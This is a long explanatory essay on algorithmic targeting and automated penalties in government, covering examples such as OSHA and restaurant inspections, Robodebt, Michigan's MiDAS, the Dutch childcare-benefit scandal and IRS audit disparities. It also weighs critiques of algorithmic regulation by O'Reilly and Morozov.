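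Employers may not have reported their injuries honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argued that choosing by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses dangerous ones that hide their injuries or have been lucky so far. Inspected employers might also report fewer injuries afterwards to avoid another visit, which would make inspections look more effective than they are. Johnson and colleagues counted only serious injuries, which are harder to hide, and got a similar result when they left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping. That is reassuring, but some employers may have hidden injuries without OSHA catching them.

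### Restaurants in Chicago

An agency usually learns about a restaurant's violation only when an inspector finds it. Chicago trained a model on 17,075 food inspections from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested it that autumn. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual way in September and October and found critical violations, the most serious kind, at 258. Analysts then worked out when inspectors would have reached each place if they had followed the model's order.

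Chicago's food inspectors, working in their usual order, found 55% of the violators in the first half of their work. Under the model's order they would have found 69%, and reached violators 7.5 days earlier on average, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. A random order would have found about 50%, so the inspectors' own order was only slightly better than chance. The model's order was clearly better, but still far from a perfect one, which would have found all 258 violators well before the halfway point.

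The simulation covered only places that inspectors did visit, so the model could only find the same violators sooner. It also assumed that a kitchen with mice on 20 October already had them on 8 September. If violations come and go, some of the model's early visits would have found nothing, and the real gain would have been smaller than 14 percentage points.

Inspection records also reflect the inspectors. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, who found that inspectors cite about 3% fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, or about 12% fewer by the fifth. A restaurant that usually gets a late visit will look cleaner in the data than it is.

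According to Food Quality & Safety, the strongest predictors in Chicago's model included location, past failures and nearby sanitation complaints. Location might matter because kitchens in some districts are dirtier, or because stricter inspectors work there. If customers are quicker to suspect some cuisines than others, their prejudice also affects the inspection schedule through their complaints. Chicago's test could not detect either problem, because it checked the model's predictions against the same kind of inspections used to train it.

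### Inspectors who ignored the list

Chicago's simulation also assumed that inspectors would follow the model's order. Boston gave its inspectors actual lists. The city had already helped to run a public contest for models that predict hygiene violations, and Glaeser, Hillis and Kominers report that the entries proved reasonably accurate on inspections carried out after the contest closed. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, then worked with the city's inspection department to compare three ways of choosing restaurants:

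- the inspectors' own judgement, which was the existing method;
- a simple ranking by the average number of violations at past inspections;
- a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, using much more data.

Both rankings predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. But *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, found that better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the department's other aims.

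An inspector can have good reasons to depart from the list. She may know that a restaurant has closed for repairs, or save an hour by visiting three places on one street. If such reasons explained most of the overrides, the department should have gained something from them, but the researchers found no real improvement on violations or on the department's other aims. This suggests that the list was better than the inspectors' judgement, and that the department lost most of the benefit by leaving the final choice to them. That doesn't mean it should have forced them to comply, since a rigid list would also have ruled out the sensible exceptions.

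The finding about the simple ranking is more useful to a small city. Averaging past violations takes only a spreadsheet, and an inspector or restaurant owner can check the result. Like OSHA's four-year count, the average provided much of the benefit that the more complex model could offer.

### A score that could not find bad hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, has a legal duty to use data to direct its inspections, according to *Wisdom of patients*, a study of patient feedback as a guide to the quality of care. In 2013 the CQC introduced a scoring tool called Intelligent Monitoring for hospital trusts, which each run one or more public hospitals. The tool combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and the share of staff vaccinated against flu.

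Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the maximum possible. For example, a trust with 150 relevant indicators could score at most 300. If 15 indicators scored 1 and three scored 2, its total would be 21, or 7%, just enough to put it in the highest of the six risk bands.

*Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) matched trusts' scores to the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave in 103 later inspections, counting "requires improvement" and "inadequate" as poor. This is a fairer test than most because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, so low-risk trusts were inspected too.

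Inspectors gave a poor rating in 39 of 50 inspections (78%) of trusts in the three higher-risk bands, and in 43 of 53 (81%) in the three lower-risk bands. The tool was right 49 times out of 103, whereas predicting a poor rating every time would have been right 82 times.

It did slightly better at finding the very worst care. Six of the 13 "inadequate" ratings came from the 27 inspections in the highest-risk band, compared with the three or four expected from a random 27. But if the CQC had inspected only that band, it would still have missed more than half of the worst trusts.

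Griffiths and colleagues could not tell from their data why the tool failed, but they suggested several explanations. The tool gave every indicator equal weight, so a low rate of flu jabs counted as much as a high death rate. Most of the data covered whole trusts, and a trust's average can hide one bad ward. The researchers recommended trying machine learning, which could correct the weights. But it would not help if the inspectors' ratings were unreliable, or if inspectors noticed things that no indicator measures.

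An agency also gains little by being selective when about four in five inspections end in a poor rating. Griffiths and colleagues thought that inspecting every trust in turn, or choosing at random, might be better than relying on a score that marks bad hospitals as safe. The CQC may have used other intelligence to decide which trusts to inspect first. This could have skewed the study's results, but the researchers could not determine whether it made the tool look better or worse.

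### When officials know more than the data

Senegal's tax administration compared officials with an algorithm directly by having inspectors choose half of its annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Firms also rated them less positively, according to *Intelligent taxation*, a summary from the International Growth Centre.

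The researchers concluded that the inspectors had real expertise in a complex task with poor data. This makes sense for tax, because the records are largely what firms chose to declare. An inspector who has worked in a district for years may know that a warehouse is much busier than its books suggest. The researchers estimated that a more sophisticated model would have helped only moderately, so the simplicity of the score was not the main problem.

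But inspectors may have worked harder on the cases they picked themselves. If so, part of the 47% reflects effort, and the experiment compares two ways of running an audit programme more than two ways of predicting evasion. That comparison is still relevant to an agency deciding whether to adopt a score, since the same inspectors would have to audit the cases the score selects.

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency found a similar weakness in a related task, assigning cases to staff. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Suggesting a completion date raised that share by about 4 points, nearly as large an effect as the choice between manager and algorithm.

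Officials don't always have useful private knowledge. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another Senegalese study, found that officials did worse than an algorithm at assessing tax, and attributed the gap to limited knowledge, not collusion. The auditors in the other study were choosing among firms they may have dealt with before, whereas officials who assess many unfamiliar taxpayers know less about them. Before buying a scoring algorithm, an agency could have its officials and the algorithm each pick targets for one year and compare the results.

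### When a score is worth following

A score is easiest to trust when the agency can measure the outcome without sending an inspector. OSHA had injury reports from workplaces that nobody visited, so researchers could tell when a prediction about them was wrong. An air pollution regulator could use satellite readings in the same way. A restaurant inspectorate or a tax office needs random visits to get equivalent information. Sending 10% of Chicago's inspections in those two months to randomly chosen places would have meant about 160 visits, enough to show over a few years whether the model was ranking some kinds of restaurant too low.

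The outcome must also be common enough for a model to learn from. Chicago's inspectors found 258 critical violations in two months, while English hospitals received 13 "inadequate" ratings in two years. Fatal explosions at chemical plants are rarer still, so a score for them would have to rely on proxies such as late maintenance. Proxies can mislead even when the model is accurate. IGC describes models that correctly identified ghost firms, which exist only on paper, in an Indian state's tax data. Enforcement did not necessarily increase, because the models' predictions did not match what officials could prove in law.

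Finally, the people under inspection must not change their behaviour to suit the score. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of this at OSHA. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but injury reports did not cluster just below it. Employers would have struggled to aim for the cutoff, because it usually changed every year and depended on injuries from two years before. OSHA also didn't tell them they were on the list until an inspector arrived. A fixed, published score would be much easier to game.

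Keeping the score secret conflicts with openness and makes the score hard to challenge. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of firms that adapt to predictable enforcement, suggests a compromise in which the rules stay public and the agency chooses some of its audits at random, so no firm can be sure of escaping one. Revising the score more often is a weaker defence against gaming, because firms may learn how the revisions work.

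The agency also has to decide what the score should maximise. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, propose ranking Pakistani taxpayers by the revenue an audit recovers immediately, its effect on what the person pays in later years, and its cost. An audit that recovers $500 and leads to ten years of honest returns may be worth more than one that recovers $2,000 once. An agency that wants only a high success rate will pursue the cases that are easiest to prove, which is one reason US tax audits so often fall on people with low incomes.

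A wrong score in these schemes usually leads to an unnecessary visit, where the inspector can see that nothing is wrong. That protection disappears when the software acts on the score without an inspection.

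## What happens when the system also imposes the penalty?

In some systems, software determines that somebody has broken a rule or owes money, and a penalty follows without an inspection unless the person objects in time. Australia and the state of Michigan used such systems to recover welfare payments, and both accused very large numbers of people without adequate evidence. Speed cameras work in a similar way, but the research on them is mostly favourable.

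### Averaging a year's pay

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, calculates many of them fortnight by fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in the past two weeks, and the benefit falls as their earnings rise. The tax office also has earnings figures from employers, but these often cover a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared the two sets of figures by computer in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software divided the tax office's total equally among the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. If a person had reported earning less than this average while on benefits, the software treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

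Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record shows only the annual total, averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, and she appears to have hidden $13,000. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 altogether, although she owes nothing.

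Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have uneven earnings. This is especially likely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

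The government had used averaging before Robodebt, but according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the main legal objection to the scheme was that it used the average as the only evidence of a debt. A gap between tax records and reported income is a good reason to ask questions. Barnold Law's *Robodebt* (2022) reprints a 2022 Senate committee report that accepted data matching as a starting point for an investigation by a person.

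### The letter and the deadline

Robodebt replaced that investigation with a deadline. The federal judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described the steps:

1. The software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct her income by a set date.
2. If she sent nothing, or too little to explain the gap, the software took the average as her real income.
3. It recalculated her benefit and sent a second letter demanding the difference.
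4. If she didn't pay, the government could take the money from her tax refund or bank account and add a penalty.

The second letter mentioned her right to a review, but to show that the average was wrong she needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes up to five years old, that nobody had warned her to keep. Former employers might have closed or lost their records. Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme had moved the complex work of fact-finding from the department to the individual, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). The software also treated a failure to reply as agreement, so a person who had moved house and never saw the letter ended up with the same debt as one who had lied.

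The inquiry found that after the system went online in 2016, no person meaningfully checked a debt before the demand went out (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. If an officer could properly check ten cases a day, or 50 a week, the department would have needed more than 400 officers to check them all.

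### Warnings from lawyers and tribunals

Before the scheme began, the government had reason to doubt that it was lawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) quoted from the findings of the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had suggested the idea in 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply.

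In February 2015 a minute to ministers noted that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. By 3 March the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated, falsely, that the government would not change how it assessed income and that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

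People who challenged their debts often won. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Murphy pointed out that the government could have followed those rulings or appealed to a court, which would have settled the question for everybody, but it did neither. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the software kept sending the same kind of demand to others. O'Reilly wanted officials to check periodically whether their algorithms were correct. The tribunal was in effect doing this for them, but they ignored the results.

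By early 2017 the scheme also faced heavy public criticism. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, responded partly by using benefit recipients' information in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. The scheme continued for nearly three more years. On 27 November 2019, in a test case called Amato, the government agreed to court declarations that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid.

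By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,100 each, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people sent in payslips showing that they had been overpaid, and the government argued that others would have owed money on a correct calculation. But it had no lawful basis for demanding the money until it had done that calculation.

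### Repayment and blame

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. Murphy approved a further settlement of $112 million in 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which lawyers used to reopen the case. They alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, without admitting liability. Of this, $475 million was for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the deal in June 2026. Most people who repaid money under an averaged debt can choose a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000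 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

About 116,000 people had registered, far fewer than had received unlawful demands. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

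Few individuals have faced consequences. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the other department in 2015, while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, but that does not settle whether he had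 done his job as a minister.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud automatically, using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which handled benefit claims from October 2013. As in Australia, the software compared records that covered different periods, in this case employers' quarterly wage reports and people's weekly benefit claims. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $7,000 in the first seven weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the last six would then appear to have earned about $540 in each week of the claim.

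MiDAS sent such people a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had meant to mislead the agency. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using after their benefits ended. Anyone who did not answer within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud. The agency then reclaimed the benefits and added a penalty of up to four times the amount. A person who had received $300 a week for six weeks would owe $1,800 in benefits and up to $7,200 in penalties.

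Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. An early state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed the cases in which people had received a penalty and not appealed. The results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

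| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators did better, though the difference doesn't measure exactly how much human judgement helped, because the software may have sent them a different kind of case. They were still wrong far too often. A person who starts from an accusation and has only the same wage records may confirm it.

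According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The others had earned their wages in weeks for which they had not claimed benefits. The agency had an interest in giving this account, and Bridge Michigan describes 40,000 people with valid claims. But even if the agency's account is right, the software was unfit for judging fraud, which depends on what a person intended. Neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of intent.

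A person's failure to appeal was also weak evidence of fraud. People resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period through appeals, only about 7% of the total. The agency reversed about 70% of the rest when it finally reviewed them. Some people probably never saw the notice, and others may not have understood it. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

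The agency had said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the findings. After claimants sued in federal court, it agreed to wider reforms in 2017, and by that August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A second group sued for damages in state court, and in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek money from the state for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn.

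### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, software chose people for checks, but a harsh rule and the officials who applied it caused most of the harm. The tax authority paid working parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

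In Yeung's scheme this is a recommendation, because a person still examined each file. But the staff did not know why a file had scored highly, which made it hard to question the choice.

Parents who failed the check were then subject to an all-or-nothing rule. If they could not document part of their childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove it had paid its own €500 share would have to return all €12,000. Many parents went into severe debt. The authority refused some of them a payment plan because it had labelled them as intentional or grossly negligent offenders. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following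 month.

Officials also found many of the victims without the model. A fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies, and in one early case stopped payments to hundreds of families who used the same agency. Nobody can say exactly how much of the harm came from the model rather than the rule. Without the score, the authority would have checked other families, and the rule would have ruined many of those instead. With a proportionate rule, most families with a high score would have faced some paperwork and perhaps lost a few hundred euros. The model did direct more of the harm towards people without Dutch nationality, which is a serious wrong in itself. A different Dutch risk-scoring system, SyRI, ended in a court ruling.

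### Why speed cameras get away with it

The best-known summary of the evidence on speed cameras is a 2010 review of 35 studies for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. Crashes near cameras fell in every study that counted them, by 8% to 49%. Crashes that caused death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44%.

The ranges are wide, and the studies were not randomised. Authorities also tend to put cameras where there has recently been a run of crashes. A junction that averages three crashes a year might have six in a bad year, get a camera, and return to three even if the camera had no effect. Better studies compare camera sites with similar roads or adjust for this return to the average. It may inflate the larger estimates, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the reductions.

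Researchers, including some at Toronto's children's hospital, reported in 2025 that the share of drivers who broke the limit near the city's schools fell by 45% when a speed camera was in place. This result is about speed, so it supports the claim about injuries only indirectly. Ontario still banned the cameras that November, and its premier called them a cash grab.

Cameras also make mistakes. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that a driver had been fined after a camera recorded his car doing 38 miles an hour while it was stopped at a red light. An audit that later became public put the city's error rate at more than 10%, and Baltimore switched its cameras off in 2013. But each ticket came with time-stamped photographs, so anybody could see that the car had not moved, whereas a person with a Robodebt had only the government's arithmetic to look at.

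The penalty is usually small as well. New York City fines the car's owner a fixed $50, adds no points to the driver's licence, and issues a ticket only when the car was more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. A wrongful fine is annoying but won't usually make anyone lose their home, and the owner can ask for a hearing to dispute it.

### What automation added

| System | Evidence for the penalty | What the person needed in order to rebut it | What was at stake |
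|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual pay spread over fortnights | Payslips or bank statements, sometimes years old | About $4,100 on average |
| MiDAS | Mismatched wage records, or no reply | An answer within about ten days | The benefits and up to four times as much again |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Incomplete paperwork | Proof of all the costs | The whole year's allowance |
| New York speed cameras | A measured speed and photographs | A reason why the ticket was wrong | $50 |

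*Inferred facts.* The first two systems penalised people for something that nobody had observed. A clerk could have made the same mistake, and officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt. Automation makes the mistake more tempting, because a computer can use only the data it has. Annual income totals were available for everybody, but fortnightly payslips were not. Officials still chose to treat the annual totals as if they showed what people had earned each fortnight.

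Speed cameras also shift the burden of proof, so that shift alone does not explain what went wrong with Robodebt. The camera identifies a car, and authorities commonly presume that the owner is responsible. Drivers tolerate this because an owner usually knows who had the car last week, and because little is at stake. Asking people to correct a record therefore seems reasonable if the correction is easy and the default penalty is small. Robodebt and MiDAS met neither condition, and either government could have written a fairer default into the same software.

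Automation made the most difference to the scale of the harm and the chance of catching the error. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. When an officer has to work through each case, her time limits how many people a bad rule can reach. After seeing ten students with summer jobs, she may also notice that something is wrong with the method. Software can send thousands of letters without either safeguard.

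Human review is weaker protection than this suggests when the rule itself is bad. Michigan's investigators got 44% of their unappealed findings wrong, and Dutch officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule by hand for years. In Australia, frontline review would have caught many false debts, but it would also have used up much of the $1.7 billion in expected savings. Leaving out human review was part of the budget plan, so it is hard to separate the automation from the policy. Automation made it affordable to raise hundreds of thousands of debts that were unlawful because of the policy itself.

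In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Australian welfare-law scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. A government that wants large savings from people on benefits, and assumes that many of them are cheating, can misuse even a well-audited system.

A modest check before launch would have prevented the worst of the harm. If Michigan's agency had picked 20 of the software's fraud findings at random and investigated them properly, it would have found about 17 to be wrong, given an error rate of 85%. One investigator could perhaps have done this in a week, before the agency collected any money.

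## Does it shift power to technical experts?

Robodebt determined who owed the government money with one piece of arithmetic, dividing a year's pay into equal fortnights. Critics of algorithmic regulation think this is typical. They argue that technical people make political decisions when they build the software, and hardly anybody else notices.

The criticism combines two claims. The first is that choosing a system's goal is a political act, and that talk of data and optimisation hides the choice. The second is that the people who build the system make policy while building it, even when politicians have already settled the goal. A government could fix either problem without fixing the other.

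### The central bank as a model

O'Reilly's programme requires a deep understanding of the outcome people want, and his best example from government is the central bank. In Beyond Transparency he grants that some groups may disagree with the US Federal Reserve about when or how fast to expand or shrink the money supply. But he thinks most people accept this kind of regulation because the goals are clear, the bank regularly publishes data on whether it is meeting them, and it changes course when it isn't.

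Those are good reasons to trust a central bank, but they pass over the conflict between its goals. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue both high employment and stable prices. The Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows where the political choice lies:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (output gap)

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. Suppose inflation is 5% and output is 4% too low. The formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 5 + 1.5 − 2, or 6.5%. If the weight on output were 1 instead of 0.5, the same data would give 4.5%. A worker about to lose her job would probably prefer the lower rate, and a pensioner living on savings the higher one. The bank cannot determine by measurement which weight is right.

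The Federal Reserve does not follow this formula mechanically. Its officials vote, and its chair has to answer questions in Congress. Central banking is also a standard example of politicians deliberately handing power to experts. The example supports O'Reilly's case only if other algorithmic regulators get similar mandates and face similar questioning.

McCormick objected that many public problems are "wicked", with no agreed outcome. O'Reilly replied that a method shouldn't be ignored just because it can't solve every problem, which is fair. McCormick then asked what the goal of an algorithm for San Francisco's housing policy would be. It could be lower rents, more new homes or fewer evictions, and each would lead to a different policy.

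O'Reilly's original example from 2011 has the same difficulty. A $7.6 billion federal programme to help homeowners escape foreclosure had reached only about 7,500 in 18 months, while banks foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. He suggested that the government set a target for the number of mortgages relieved and let the banks meet it. But that would give banks a reason to start with the borrowers who needed the least help. He thought it would be even better to specify the conditions that justified relief. That is a better target, but it requires deciding which homeowners deserve help, and people disagree about that.

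### "For whom are they working?"

Morozov replied to O'Reilly in 2014 that asking whether a system works is not enough, because it may work for some people at the expense of others. He discusses Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, which compares people's spending with their declared income. It might catch a shopkeeper who reports €20,000 and buys a yacht, but Morozov objects that such tools don't work against very rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into the law.

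Morozov also argues that algorithmic regulation controls effects and neglects causes, an idea he takes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. For example, a British think tank proposed tax rebates for people who stay slim, drink less or give up smoking. A device can record a person's weight, but not the influence of food companies or the effects of poverty, so the policy treats illness as a personal failing. He calls the result a "politics without politics", in which disagreement looks like a problem that more data will solve.

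This is a good account of what governments are tempted to measure, but they do not have to use the technology on individuals. In Surat the regulator put monitors on factories, and in China the central government used them to watch mayors. Morozov also overestimates how well such systems work when he calls them "terrifyingly efficient". The truck logs have not clearly prevented crashes, and the English hospital score was little better than guesswork.

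He also doesn't show that technical experts choose the goals. Ministers approved Robodebt, and the budget included the savings they wanted. His stronger point is that describing a policy in technical terms makes such choices harder to see.

### Which unpaid tax?

American tax audits allow a direct test because researchers have recreated the selection of taxpayers with a different goal. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low- and middle-income workers and pays more to those with children. If the credit is larger than the tax owed, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays out the difference. About 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, but around 40% or more of individual audits in recent years have been of claimants. Software selects most of these audits, which are usually done by post. In about two-thirds of cases, the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends.

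Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- They counted a person with a 50% probability as half Black and half non-Black. This tends to understate the gap, because it hides any difference between Black and non-Black people who have the same estimated probability.
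- They fitted a straight line to show how audit rates rose with the probability, and compared its two ends. This tends to overstate the gap, because people with high probabilities may also be poorer, and the IRS may audit them more for that reason.

North Carolina voter records, in which many people had stated their race, confirmed that the errors ran in those directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

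Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but that explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits. The software did not use race as an input, so it could not have treated two identical returns differently because of race.

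To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the selective-data problem described earlier. They then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants to audit, the share audited in 2014.

| How the IRS would choose whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
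| Largest wrongly claimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the goal changes from wrongly claimed credits to total unpaid tax. The EITC claimants who owe the most often have large business incomes but report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Wrongly claimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suspect this is partly because Black couples are less likely to be married, and the rules don't let people claim an unmarried partner's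 child, even one they help to support.

Pursuing total unpaid tax would also find more money. The returns selected for this goal averaged $10,164 in unpaid tax, against $5,952 for those selected for wrongly claimed credits. But the audits would cost much more. The IRS spends about $370 on auditing an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 on any other. Returns with substantial business income would go from 3% of the audits to 93%, raising the average cost from roughly $33 to $345. The extra tax would easily cover this, but with its existing staff the IRS would have to audit fewer people.

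The existing goal is defensible, since about a quarter of spending on the Earned Income Tax Credit is paid in error and a government may reasonably care more about wrong payments than about uncollected taxes. But Congress did not require the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits first. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. Politicians therefore made part of the choice, and the agency made the rest when it decided which errors to pursue.

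The goal was not secret either, since a government report had described it in 2015. But the public could not see how it affected different groups. That supports a narrower version of the critics' claim, that people can know a system's goal without knowing that a different goal would put the burden on somebody else.

Even the simulations kept the number of EITC audits fixed, though that number is a political choice. Morozov would ask why the IRS was auditing so many poor people at all. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

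### What the IRS changed

The IRS accepted the main finding quickly. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's own early research suggested the same thing, and that it was considering targeting "broader tax issues" instead. That September, Werfel (2023) announced in *Prepared Remarks* that the IRS would greatly reduce postal audits of people claiming such credits, update its risk scoring and test two other ways of choosing returns to audit.

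The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the number of EITC audits had fallen significantly and that the IRS was using a new scoring model. In August 2024, the IRS had also begun a pilot to test Elzayn and colleagues' proposal by selecting EITC returns for their business expenses. It hoped to keep costs down by doing these audits by post.

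But the IRS had not set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap or decided what it would do with the results. Managers told TIGTA that they wanted to choose people solely on the risk of "noncompliance". That criterion is not neutral, because wrongly claiming a child and hiding business income are both noncompliance, and the choice between them produced or reversed the gap. The IRS agreed to define measures and monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

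Hood (2026) reported in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that IRS audits still fell mainly on the two ends of the income scale in September 2026. The agency also had hundreds of uses for AI, and Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that it had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists audit selection among the agency's AI uses and describes its future funding, strategy and staffing as uncertain.

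### Policy made while building

The IRS results also show how much a system's builders can change the effects of a goal that somebody else chose. If the IRS had known exactly who had wrongly claimed credits, the audit rate for Black claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points higher than for others. With a model's predictions instead, the gap was 1.75 points, about 60% wider, although no official had decided to widen it.

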